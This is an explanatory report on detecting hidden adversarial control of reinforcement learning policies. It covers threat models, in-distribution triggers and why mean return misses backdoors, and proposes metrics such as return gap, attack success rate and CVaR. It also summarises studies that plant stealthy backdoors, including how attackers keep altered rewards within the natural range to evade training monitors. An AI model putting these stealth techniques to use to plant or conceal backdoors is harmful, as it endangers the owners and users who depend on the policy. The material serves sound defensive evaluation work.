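# Detecting hidden adversarial control of learned policies

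## Policies, returns and the ways an adversary can reach them

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to act. A program called the agent tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, so the rule is encoded in thousands or millions of numbers. A person cannot read these numbers like program code, so the policy's owner mostly has to judge it by running it.

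A policy can pass that kind of test and still be steered by an outsider who knows that a certain input, opponent's move or arrangement of nearby objects makes it do something its owner never wanted. Researchers have created such hidden control on purpose by tampering with training, and have also found it in policies that nobody had tampered with.

At time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ. The agent often cannot see the whole state, so it gets an observation oₜ instead. It takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action for each observation. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the episode return G is the total reward collected in it. The mean return J(π) is the average of G over many episodes, or strictly its expected value. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues,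 2026) uses the strict definition for its benchmark. Training algorithms often give later rewards less weight than early ones, but evaluators commonly report the plain sum.

### The LavaWorld task

A small grid puzzle called LavaWorld contains all of these. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) adapted it from MiniGrid, a popular library of grid environments, in *Backdoors in DRL*. It was also used in TrojAI, a programme on tampered models run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the programme's results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

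The agent starts in the top-left corner of the grid and must reach a green goal square in the bottom-right. A line of lava with a single gap crosses the grid. The line's direction, its position and the location of the gap change randomly between episodes. The state is the whole grid, but the agent observes only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it. Three numbers describe each square, giving the square's type, some information about the agent, and a colour. The agent's three actions are going forward, turning left and turning right.

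An agent that reaches the goal at step t earns a reward of 1 - 0.9t/T, where T is the most steps an episode allows. Everything else earns 0, and lava ends the episode. Because only the final step can earn a reward, that reward is also the episode return. If T is 300, an agent that arrives at step 30 scores 0.91, one that arrives at step 299 scores about 0.10, and one that walks into lava or runs out of time scores 0.

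In the backdoored version, an adversary alters an observation before it reaches the policy, either by adding the same constant to every number in it or by multiplying every number by the same constant. The grid itself does not change. The backdoored policy finds the gap and crosses on ordinary observations, but walks into the lava on altered ones. Ashcraft and colleagues trained this behavior with a second reward, which applied only to the altered episodes and rewarded the agent for entering lava but not for reaching the goal. The "poisoned reward" in their tables is this second reward, so a high figure means that the agent reliably dies. Those same episodes score 0 under the true task reward.

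### Where an adversary can get in

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states what the adversary can access, what it knows and what it wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists six attacker capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the data the model receives in use. The taxonomy separately classifies attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. An adversary has four possible points of access to a learned policy: the training process, the finished weights, the observations at run time, and the other agents or objects nearby.

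Training gives an adversary the most access, because it involves the data, the rewards and the simulator. Whoever trains the policy can alter all three, and the trainer is often not the user. *PNAct* (2025) assumes a user who outsources training or downloads a ready-made policy. An employee could also be the adversary. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by modifying code.

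Simulator developers are a less obvious case. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only take in actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the reward. A malicious developer, or a cloud company that hosts the simulator, could therefore change what the agent sees and how its actions play out, but could not read or change the rewards. Earlier backdoor attacks needed to do at least one of these, in some cases using malware that reached into the training machine's memory. Rathbun and colleagues planted a backdoor without doing either, and it still worked when they moved the policy to a real wheeled robot. Keeping the reward code in-house is therefore not much of a safeguard. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker has even less access and is an outside agent that plants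 the backdoor just by taking part in the victim's training.

An adversary who holds the finished weights doesn't need to interfere with the original training. They can download a public model, fine-tune it to add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name, which is one of the threats TrojAI set out to cover. Reese and colleagues also describe ways of editing weights directly, so far on language models, that need far fewer examples than fine-tuning. Anyone who runs or breaks into a model-hosting service has this access. The security firm Wiz found misconfigurations at SAP and Hugging Face that let its researchers reach customers' private models or other files. It is hard to say how often anyone has used such access in a real attack. TrojAI's detectors, tried on models from public repositories, found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but they could have missed one.

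An adversary with run-time access can alter the data passing from the sensor to the network. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) was an early study of such an adversary, who could make limited changes to a trained policy's raw input. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) describes a real-world version in which a cyberattack on battlefield sensors makes them send corrupted data. The LavaWorld trigger needs this access because rearranging the grid would not change the input values in the same way. Ashcraft and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for most systems. Placing a printed pattern in front of the camera is easier but affects fewer of the policy's inputs. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which tested printed triggers on a TurtleBot3 robot, notes that the attacker cannot control the robot's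 other sensor readings.

Most outsiders have none of this. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Policies* that a pedestrian can change what a car's camera records only by acting physically, and cannot make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot edit anyone else's. Their attacker controls one player in a two-player simulated robot game and tries to defeat a frozen victim policy using only that player's movements. NIST's nearest category, control of testing data, fits someone editing an image file better than it fits someone moving around in the same space as the victim.

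This is the most widely available of the four kinds of access, since every road user has it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks of this type as needing no access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards, but Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary unlimited samples of the victim's actions. In practice, the attacker needs a copy of the policy to practise on, or a great many encounters with it.

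### Planted control and found control

An adversary needs one kind of access to plant a backdoor, either during training or in the weights, and another to trigger it later. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

The second half can require very little, though. Ashcraft and colleagues built a variant called Randomized LavaWorld, which places ten lava squares at random, and used a plus sign made of five of them as the trigger. This pattern can appear by chance in an unmodified grid, but rarely does. A trigger that can occur naturally in the environment is called an in-distribution trigger. In another of their tasks, a small wheeled robot drives among wandering blocks, and the trigger is two blocks keeping fixed positions around it. Reese and colleagues compare these blocks to malicious bystanders, who could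 trigger the robot by walking alongside it in the right formation, without touching its electronics. For this reason, Ashcraft and colleagues regard in-distribution triggers as the more serious threat.

In found control, the adversary takes an honestly trained policy and searches for something that makes it misbehave, as Gleave and colleagues did. From the outside, the result can look just like a backdoor. TrojAI's evaluators had this problem with image classifiers. A patch that causes a strong misclassification may be a planted trigger or an adversarial example, which is an input optimised to fool a clean network. The evaluators trained their test models to resist adversarial examples partly to keep the two apart, but the confusion still affected results throughout the programme. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a network learns from its training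 data (always associating cows with grass, for instance) and which an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger.

The origin of a weakness affects what the owner does next, although it makes no difference to a person standing in front of the robot. A planted backdoor points to a supplier or an insider, and retraining from trusted materials should remove it. If the adversary found the weakness rather than planting it, that suggests a problem with the training method, and the next policy trained the same way may well have it too.

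### What the adversary is after

An adversary may want the policy to fail or to do one particular thing. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) calls attacks of the second kind "behavior-targeted". Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, illustrate the difference with a robot that collects coins. An attack that minimises the robot's return will keep it away from the coins, but minimising return is the wrong objective if the attacker wants the robot to run into a bomb, because the reward doesn't account for bombs. *SEBA* (2025) scores its targeted attacks without using reward, counting an attack as successful if a chosen component of the victim's action, such as one joint's movement, falls within a range set by the attacker.

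LavaWorld is a small example of the same thing. An agent that spins in place until time runs out scores 0, and so does one that walks into the lava. Either outcome satisfies an adversary who wants the agent to fail, but only the second satisfies one who wants it to enter the lava, and the return is the same for both outcomes. An adversary who only wanted the agent to turn one full circle before crossing could have complete control over that small piece of behaviour, while the four extra steps would lower the return by only 0.012 at T = 300.

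### Distribution shift, and two meanings of controllability

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people trained or tested a policy and the situations it later meets. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) classify shifts by which of five parts of a single step has changed. In LavaWorld a shift could affect the starting state (the agent begins in another corner), the observation (someone adds a constant to it), the policy as implemented (a compressed copy of the network picks slightly different actions), the dynamics (the floor is slippery) or the reward (entering lava earns a positive reward). Good results under one kind of shift do not establish good results under another. None of the studies that Wibowo, Santos and colleagues selected had tested a change in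 the observations, which is where the LavaWorld trigger acts.

Many shifts occur without an adversary. Chen and colleagues list adversarial attack as one cause alongside noise, uncertain models and the gap between simulation and reality. A dirty lens and an adversary can both corrupt an observation, but the adversary can choose the most effective corruption. In-distribution triggers fit the concept of a shift awkwardly, because the plus sign of lava already occurs in the ordinary environment and the adversary changes only how often it appears.

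"Controllability" has two nearly opposite meanings. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, use it for the ability of authorised people to stop, override or redirect a running system, which is desirable. In the study of hidden control, it means how far an adversary with stated access can move a policy's behaviour towards a chosen goal. A robot with a working stop button can still be highly controllable in this second, undesirable sense. Controllability in this sense depends heavily on the adversary's access. An adversary who can rewrite the observations of a backdoored LavaWorld policy can send it into the lava almost at will, while one who can only rearrange the grid cannot use that trigger at all.

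### How people ordinarily evaluate a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the usual procedure, which is to freeze the policy, switch off the random exploration used in training, run several episodes for each scenario and random seed, and aggregate the logs with confidence intervals. The estimate of J(π) is the mean of the episode returns G₁ to Gₙ. For robots, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) adds that a report should state whether the starting conditions were meant to match those in training or differ from them.

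Research papers often also average returns across training runs. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fairly typical case, uses as its main measure the undiscounted episode return, averaged within each run and then across ten runs with different seeds. This is a sensible way to test a training method. But a buyer needs to assess one set of weights from one supplier, and the spread across someone else's ten runs is of little use for that.

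Ashcraft and colleagues used a similar check to decide when to stop training a LavaWorld policy. Every 100,000 observations, they paused training and ran 100 episodes. A clean policy was finished once it reached the goal in more than 98 per cent of them. Backdoored policies had to meet the same threshold on unaltered observations. A buyer who repeated this test on a delivered policy would be measuring performance that its maker had already ensured, and none of the 100 episodes would include an altered observation.

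## Why the mean return can look normal, and what to measure instead

A longer or more varied test than that 100-episode check might occasionally include the trigger, but the mean return would still barely change.

### Dilution

Let q be the share of test episodes in which the policy observes the trigger. Let J_clean be the policy's mean return without the trigger and J_triggered its mean return with it, both scored by the true task reward. The expected mean over the whole test is

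J_test = (1 − q) · J_clean + q · J_triggered

so the trigger lowers the mean by q · (J_clean − J_triggered). At q = 0 the backdoor leaves no trace, however badly the policy behaves when triggered.

A backdoored LavaWorld policy might have a clean mean return of 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between episodes. These numbers are illustrative; Ashcraft and colleagues measured clean means of 0.90 to 0.92. The agent always dies when the trigger appears, so its triggered return is 0. If the trigger appears in one test episode in 10,000, the triggered fraction is q = 0.0001 and the mean return falls by 0.0001 × 0.82 = 0.000082.

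To notice this, an evaluator has to separate it from luck. The standard error of a mean over n episodes is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns, and a common convention treats a difference as real once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The occasional zeros widen the spread slightly:

σ² = (1 − q) · 0.05² + q(1 − q) · 0.82² ≈ 0.00257, so σ ≈ 0.0507

Setting 1.96 × 0.0507/√n equal to 0.000082 gives

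n = (1.96 × 0.0507 / 0.000082)² ≈ 1.47 million

So the evaluator needs about 1.5 million episodes, even if they already know that the clean mean is exactly 0.82. A test of this size would still miss the drop about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it takes about 3 million episodes.

Finding a single triggered episode takes far fewer episodes than detecting the drop in the mean. The chance that n episodes include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,960, so about 30,000 episodes give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With that many episodes, the standard error of the mean is still 0.00029, more than three times the drop. An evaluator who checks each episode will probably find a death in the lava, but would have almost no chance of noticing anything from the mean alone.

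This works only if ordinary deaths are very rare, as the standard deviation of 0.05 implies. A policy that barely met the 98 per cent threshold used by Ashcraft and colleagues would fail in about 600 of the 30,000 episodes without any trigger. The three or so triggered deaths would look like the rest unless someone checked what the agent had seen.

A q of 0.0001 is plausible for an in-distribution trigger. In Randomized LavaWorld, if the ten lava squares are placed uniformly at random, the plus sign appears in roughly 1 grid in 10,000 when all 11 by 11 squares are available, or 1 in 2,400 when the outer ring is wall. Other triggers are far rarer. In Colorful Memory, another task by Ashcraft and colleagues, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. The trigger is a pattern of colours on nine wall squares. Six colours allow 10,077,696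 patterns, so if all are equally likely, it takes about 30 million episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger. The backdoored agents at first also misbehaved on patterns that only resembled the trigger, which would have made them easier to catch, but further training reduced this.

### States the policy never visits

For the original LavaWorld trigger, the constant added to every number in the observation, q is exactly 0 in ordinary testing and more episodes do not help. The mean return is a sum over every possible course an episode could take, weighted by its probability:

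J(π) = Σ p(τ | π) · G(τ)

Here τ is one complete sequence of states and actions, and its probability is the product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The policy's choice in a situation affects the sum only through sequences that reach that situation. If all of those sequences have probability zero, someone could change the policy's behaviour there in any way without changing J(π).

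Backdoor designers rely on the mean return looking normal. In their formal model, Rathbun and colleagues require the triggered states to lie outside the set of ordinary states. They define stealth as matching the value that an honestly trained policy would achieve from each ordinary state. They prove that any policy optimal in their tampered training environment is also optimal at the original task. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, and clumsy attacks lower the clean return. But a high clean return is one of the attacker's objectives, so it is poor evidence that there was no attack.

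The policy also affects which situations come up. In Randomized LavaWorld the agent can reach the goal without ever seeing the trigger, a plus sign, so Ashcraft and colleagues recorded whether it saw the trigger in each episode. An evaluator who places triggers in the grid but skips this check will count some untriggered episodes as triggered and make the backdoor look weaker than it is.

### Different behaviour, same return

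The return reduces a whole episode to one number, and many different episodes have the same return. In LavaWorld, this is true of both successful and failed episodes. When an agent has to cross a vertical line of lava through a gap further down the grid, it can often turn downwards at any of several columns and take the same number of steps. An adversary who chose the column would control the agent's route without lowering the return.

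The mean return is even less useful for detecting an attack when the reward and the adversary's goal are aligned. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied policies trained to maximise a task reward while keeping within safety limits. They altered the policies' observations in two ways, one designed to maximise safety violations and the other to maximise the reward. The reward-maximising attack was strong, causing unsafe behaviour while keeping the reward high. This makes sense if keeping within a limit reduces the reward. For instance, a robot rewarded for covering ground may get more reward by ignoring a speed limit. Someone watching its return would see no drop, and possibly an improvement.

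### Averaging hides the tail

Suppose one policy scores 0.82 in every episode and another scores 0.90 in 91 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Their means are almost equal. The second policy's failures are in the log but can't be seen in the mean, which is a different problem from a trigger that rarely comes up.

The sample mean can mislead more seriously when failures are very severe. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that considers one at-fault accident bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, but its measured average stays positive until the first crash. They also tested simulated humanoids whose task was to stay standing. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 10,000 episodes would have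 had about a 90% chance of recording no falls.

Averaging over attacks can also hide severe failures. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested five agents against 432 trained attackers that altered the agents' observations. One agent never suffered a catastrophic loss, yet it ranked below an agent that did by both mean and median over attackers. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) similarly reports that the training methods with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

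### What a run without failures proves

Suppose none of n independent test episodes fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give such a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a policy has no failures in n episodes, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from medicine. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests. The risk could still be as high as 3 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering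 and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples larger than 30. In smaller samples it overstates the bound somewhat (30 per cent instead of 26 at n = 10).

A perfect score in the 100-episode LavaWorld check would therefore only put the failure rate below 3 per cent. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 episodes without a failure, the same figure as before because the equation is the same. Uesato and colleagues use the looser rule that bounding a failure rate at ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. With exactly 1/ε episodes, a policy that fails at rate ε still gets through without a failure 37 per cent of the time. With 2/ε it does so about 14 per cent of the time. (Their appendix gives more than 50 per cent for the second figure, apparently by mistake.)

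Quigley and colleagues find the rule too pessimistic for comparing two medical procedures and suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after zero events. For 50 patients, that gives a risk of 0.8 per cent, compared with the rule's upper bound of 6 per cent. The lower estimate is reasonable if the next 50 patients resemble the last 50. It is of little use to a security evaluator, because an adversary has no reason to keep conditions the same.

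The bound has the same limitation, because it covers only the distribution that the test sampled. Thirty million unaltered LavaWorld episodes without a death would correctly put the death rate on unaltered episodes below 1 in 10 million, but the agent would still walk into the lava the next time someone altered its observations. The test can sample an in-distribution trigger, but only at its natural rate. If the agent dies whenever it sees the plus sign, and at no other time, the adversary can raise its death rate from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 by arranging the lava in that shape.

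The episodes also need to be independent. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator repeats the same episode whenever it starts from the same layout, so 30,000 runs over 50 layouts produce only 50 distinct episodes.

### The return gap

If the evaluator has the trigger, or a candidate for it, the obvious step is to stop mixing the two kinds of episode and subtract one mean from the other:

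return gap = J_clean − J_triggered

In the LavaWorld example this is 0.82, ten thousand times the effect on the mixed average, so a few dozen episodes of each kind are plenty. Running both kinds on the same starting layouts reduces the noise further.

The clean and triggered returns must both be measured with the true task reward. Ashcraft and colleagues list a clean reward of 0.92 and a poisoned reward of 0.95 for one set of backdoored LavaWorld policies. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.03, which would suggest that the trigger helped the agent. But the agent died in 98 per cent of the triggered episodes, so the true triggered return cannot have been above about 0.02.

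A trigger can make the task harder for any policy, so a gap is not always evidence of a backdoor. For example, two blocks that stay beside a wheeled robot may get in its way however it was trained. The evaluator should therefore also measure the gap for a policy known to be clean, if there is one. It is also unclear how large a gap should count as evidence. In a simulated task called Ant, *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a method for finding and neutralising backdoors, compares the loss of return caused by a candidate trigger with the results of 500 random action sequences. It accepts the candidate only if it stands out statistically from them.

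The return gap misses any control that the task reward doesn't register, and without the trigger nobody can calculate it.

### Attack success rate and distance from the target

The attack success rate measures obedience directly. Write a⁺ for the action the adversary wants and δ(s) for state s with the trigger added. Where the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, Rathbun and colleagues use

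attack success rate = average over states s of π(a⁺ | δ(s))

which is the average probability that the triggered policy takes the wanted action. Robot actions are usually lists of continuous numbers, one for each motor, and an exact match is too much to ask. In that case they count a success if every number in the action is within 0.2 of the target.

Other researchers count whole episodes instead of steps, and the two success rates can differ a lot. If an adversary needs ten particular actions in a row and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time independently, the whole sequence succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. But one wrong acceleration at a junction may be enough, so even a low success rate per step can be dangerous.

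A backdoored policy's success rate also needs to be compared with a clean policy's, because a clean policy sometimes does what the adversary wants anyway. In Randomized LavaWorld, clean policies were scored as succeeding at the backdoor task in 23 to 25 per cent of triggered episodes, probably because reaching the goal counted as correct whenever the agent had not seen the trigger.

The 0.2 tolerance is a hard cut-off, and partial control can fall just outside it. Suppose the trigger moves a motor command from 1.0 to −0.7 when the adversary wanted −1.0. The success rate is 0, although the motor has reversed. The average distance from the target shows the change:

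distance = E[ maxᵢ |a⁺ᵢ − aᵢ| ]

This measure takes the largest distance between a motor command and its target in each action, then averages those distances over triggered states. In the example, the average falls from 2.0 to 0.3. Because the measure uses only the motor furthest from its target, it can miss an attack that controls all the others perfectly. It also doesn't measure consequences, since the same distance can be trivial on an open floor and fatal beside a staircase.

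Both measures assume a single target action, whereas many adversaries want a course of behaviour that calls for different actions at different moments. Bai and colleagues handle this by training a second policy that behaves as the adversary would like. They then compare the attacked policy with it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

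D(π_attacked ‖ π_wanted) = Σ π_attacked(a | s) · log [π_attacked(a | s) / π_wanted(a | s)]

The sum runs over the possible actions and is zero when the two policies choose each action with the same probability. Low values across many states mean that the adversary has got the behaviour it wanted. But the evaluator has to guess what that behaviour is, and a policy being steered toward a different goal may get a normal score.

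### Safety cost, kept apart from reward

Liu and colleagues' reward-maximising attack is a good reason to record harm separately. A cost function c gives each step a number, for example 1 if the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) adds these up over an episode and takes the expected value:

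J_c = E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The increase in J_c under attack, compared with no attack, measures the loss of safety.

Totals can mislead when an attack shortens the episode. Suppose a robot normally runs for 1,000 steps and violates a limit in 5 per cent of them, which gives 50 violations. Under attack, it violates the limit in 40 per cent of its steps but falls over after 50 steps, which gives only 20 violations, so it appears safer. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* therefore also reports how often episodes end early and the violation rate per step, which is the total number of violations divided by the total number of steps over all episodes.

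A cost function covers only the harms that someone thought to include. The table scores three possible triggered behaviours in LavaWorld, assuming each happens every time. It uses a clean mean of 0.82, a limit of 300 steps and a cost of 1 for entering lava.

| Triggered behaviour | Return gap | Safety cost | Success rate at the adversary's own goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks into the lava | 0.82 | 1 | 100% |
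| Spins until time runs out | 0.82 | 0 | 100% |
| Turns one full circle, then crosses | 0.012 | 0 | 100% |

In the bottom row, only the last column shows the adversary's control. The evaluator can't fill in that column without knowing that the adversary wanted a circle.

### Minimum return and CVaR

The minimum return is the lowest score in a set, G_min = min(G₁, …, Gₙ). When each score comes from a single episode, the minimum is a crude measure because adding episodes can lower it but never raise it, and in LavaWorld one ordinary death brings it to 0 for both clean and backdoored policies.

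The minimum score is more useful when taken across attackers, where each score is already an average of many episodes. Andam and colleagues used six methods to train policies to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and let attackers change each observed number by at most 0.15. The policy with the highest unattacked return, 5,666, was trained with WocaR-RL, a method meant to make policies robust, but its return fell to −89 under the strongest attack. The policy trained with another method, SA-Reg, had an unattacked return of only 4,903 but still returned 3,796 in the worst case. Someone choosing by unattacked return would have picked the WocaR-RL policy.

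A minimum depends on a single result. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over a stated fraction α of the worst results. With the returns sorted from lowest to highest as G₍₁₎, G₍₂₎ and so on, and k = αn,

CVaR_α = (G₍₁₎ + … + G₍ₖ₎) / k

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to repeated runs of a fixed policy, following the reliability measures of 2019. With α = 1 per cent and 10,000 episodes, CVaR is the mean return of the 100 episodes with the lowest returns.

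CVaR reduces dilution without removing it. In the example with q = 0.0001, triggered episodes make up 1 per cent of the worst 1 per cent. If the clean returns are roughly bell-shaped, CVaR at α = 0.01 falls from about 0.687 to 0.680, which is more than 80 times the drop in the mean but still easy to overlook. At α = 0.0001 it falls to 0, though estimating it then takes tens of thousands of episodes. At q = 0, neither CVaR over episodes nor the mean reveals the hidden control.

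Applied to attackers, the same formula averages the returns under the most damaging fraction α of attacks. The choice of α can change which method ranks higher. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, Andam and colleagues' method beat SA-Reg for α up to 0.02 and lost to it above that. They suggest a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad set of attacks also matters.

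CVaR also depends on which attackers are in the set. If one of 100 attackers is strong and the rest are weak, CVaR at 1 per cent is the return under the strong one alone. With 900 more weak attackers, the worst 1 per cent consists of the strong one and nine weak ones, so the policy looks much safer although it hasn't changed. Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that worked best against one policy often did poorly against another, so a set of attackers borrowed from tests of another policy may well be mostly weak. Reports should therefore give the minimum return alongside CVaR.

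### Writing controllability down

Most of these measures follow a common pattern: choose something the adversary wants, and see how far an attack moves it. Let U(π, ν) be the expected value of the adversary's objective when attack ν acts on policy π, and let U(π, 0) be its value without an attack. For a class of attackers A, defined by a threat model, controllability is

C(π, A) = max over ν in A of [ U(π, ν) − U(π, 0) ]

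This notation is just for convenience; the literature has no established metric of this name. If U is the negative of the return, C is the return gap under the most damaging attack in the class. If U is the safety cost, C is the largest increase in that cost. If U is the probability of a target action, C is the attack success rate minus its baseline.

A value of C is meaningful only for a specified objective and class of attacks. Widening the class cannot lower C, because the wider class still includes the original attacks.

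The evaluator has to choose U without knowing what the adversary wants. *Plan2Cleanse* recommends that practitioners write their own criteria when the reward doesn't reflect the bad behaviour. In practice, the evaluator lists the things the policy must never do and measures C for each.

The maximum is harder to estimate because nobody can try every attack in a class. A test gives only the largest change that its own attackers produced, so the true value of C may be higher.

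## What backdoor experiments show about clean and triggered scores

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can compare the policy's scores with and without the trigger. Their experiments are the best evidence of how normal a backdoored policy looks in ordinary testing and how badly it behaves once triggered.

A complete experiment also tests a control policy, trained without a backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. This gives four scores, but few published studies report all of them.

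### Atari games and two-player contests

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), one of the first backdoor studies in deep reinforcement learning, does report all four. It used six Atari video games, a standard test bed in which the policy sees the screen and picks the moves. The trigger was a small patch in the top left corner of the image. The study considered two adversaries. The stronger one sells training as a service and can change observations, actions and rewards. The weaker one controls only the game environment and can't change the actions. To make the policy take one particular action, it was enough to alter 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 per cent.

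In Breakout, the measure was the number of consecutive states the policy survived before losing a life. In the triggered runs, the patch stayed on screen from a random moment until the policy lost a life.

| Breakout policy | Mean survival, no trigger | Mean survival, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honestly trained | 613 | 723 |
| Backdoored by the strong adversary | 660 | 24 |
| Backdoored by the weaker adversary | 621 | 26 |
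| Backdoored to act at random | 741 | 20 |

Without the trigger, the honest policy had the shortest survival of the four. This difference means little, since the standard deviations run from 364 to 549, but a buyer comparing these policies would have had no reason to avoid the backdoored ones. The trigger patch did not harm the honest policy, so the collapse in the other three rows comes from the backdoor.

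Painting a patch on the screen requires access to the policy's input. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. The adversary has full control of training, but afterwards only needs to play against the victim. In four simulated contests between two robots, the opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still briefly, which the rules allow. The victim's network carries information from one step to the next, so the victim keeps playing to lose after the opponent starts moving again.

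Wang and colleagues played 1,000 games in each condition and repeated the training three times. In three of the four contests, the backdoored policy won 47 to 50 per cent of its untriggered games, within about a percentage point of an honest policy's win rate. When triggered, it won 10 to 24 per cent. The attack was less well hidden in the fourth contest, Sumo, where the backdoored policy won 28.1 per cent of its untriggered games, against 35.5 per cent for an honest policy. Over 1,000 games each, that difference is more than three standard errors, so a buyer with an honest policy for comparison could have noticed it.

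Ties complicate these results. In Run to Goal, where each robot tries to reach its own finish line first, the humanoid victim's win rate fell from 47.1 to 9.9 per cent under the trigger. Its loss rate also fell, from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent, because 69.3 per cent of the games ended in ties. The paper's text describes losses as rising throughout, but its table shows them falling in this game. An evaluator who counted a tie as half a win would find that the average score fell only from about 0.47 to 0.45, and would probably conclude that the trigger did almost nothing.

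The honest baseline comes from two normal agents playing each other, so it doesn't measure how an honest policy fares against an opponent that freezes, although other results make the answer fairly clear. In the four-legged robot version of Run to Goal, the victim won 40.9 per cent of games when the opponent froze for 5 steps and 5.0 per cent when it froze for 100. An opponent that freezes for longer should be easier to beat, so this pattern is hard to explain without the backdoor.

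### Less access to the training

Later researchers studied how little an adversary needs to interfere with training to plant a backdoor. Three of the main studies come from one group at Northeastern University and share tasks, training code and measures, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The first, *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), assumes an adversary who has broken into the training server. The adversary waits for an episode to finish, then alters some of the recorded observations and rewards but not the actions. The six tasks were two Atari games, car racing, merging on a motorway, driving a small robot car and trading bitcoin. Over three training runs per task, the policies took the adversary's chosen action 100 per cent of the time on every task when the trigger was present. Without it, their returns averaged at least 96.5 per cent of an honest policy's.

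That last figure is the best of several results and should not be taken as typical for the robot car task. The paper's appendix lists six combinations of attack settings for that task, all with perfect attack success. One kept 96.5 per cent of the honest return and the other five kept between 73.6 and 94.0 per cent, with standard deviations of 25 to 43 percentage points. Selecting the best result can still be realistic, because an adversary can also try several settings and deliver the policy that performed best.

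Attacks of this kind could also leave traces in the training data. In the Atari game Q\*bert, rewards naturally lie between 0 and 1, while SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced altered rewards as high as 6 and as low as -5. Flagging any reward outside the natural range would catch this without false alarms, provided that someone monitors rewards during training. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) therefore keeps every altered reward within the range already seen. To make up for the weaker rewards, the adversary also falsifies the record of which actions the agent took.

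The experiments covered seven tasks, with five training runs each. Attack success was 100 per cent on five tasks, 93.2 per cent on a network defence task called CAGE-2 and 61.6 per cent on motorway merging. Under the same limits on reward, SleeperNets fell to 1.5 per cent on motorway merging, where it had previously reached 100. On the four Atari games, clean returns ranged from 7 per cent below to 6 per cent above those of the honest policies that the same group later reported for these games. A buyer of the finished policy sees only the clean returns and cannot inspect the training rewards.

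Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is easy to attack because the target action was standing still, which the player can often do for several steps without penalty. In motorway merging, the target action can cause a crash, which ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward. A 100 per cent attack success rate in Breakout may therefore do less damage than a 61.6 per cent rate in motorway merging. The comparison also suggests that tasks with immediate, heavy penalties for mistakes are harder to backdoor, although the motorway rate rose to 93.4 per cent when the researchers gave the adversary a better estimate of which actions were valuable.

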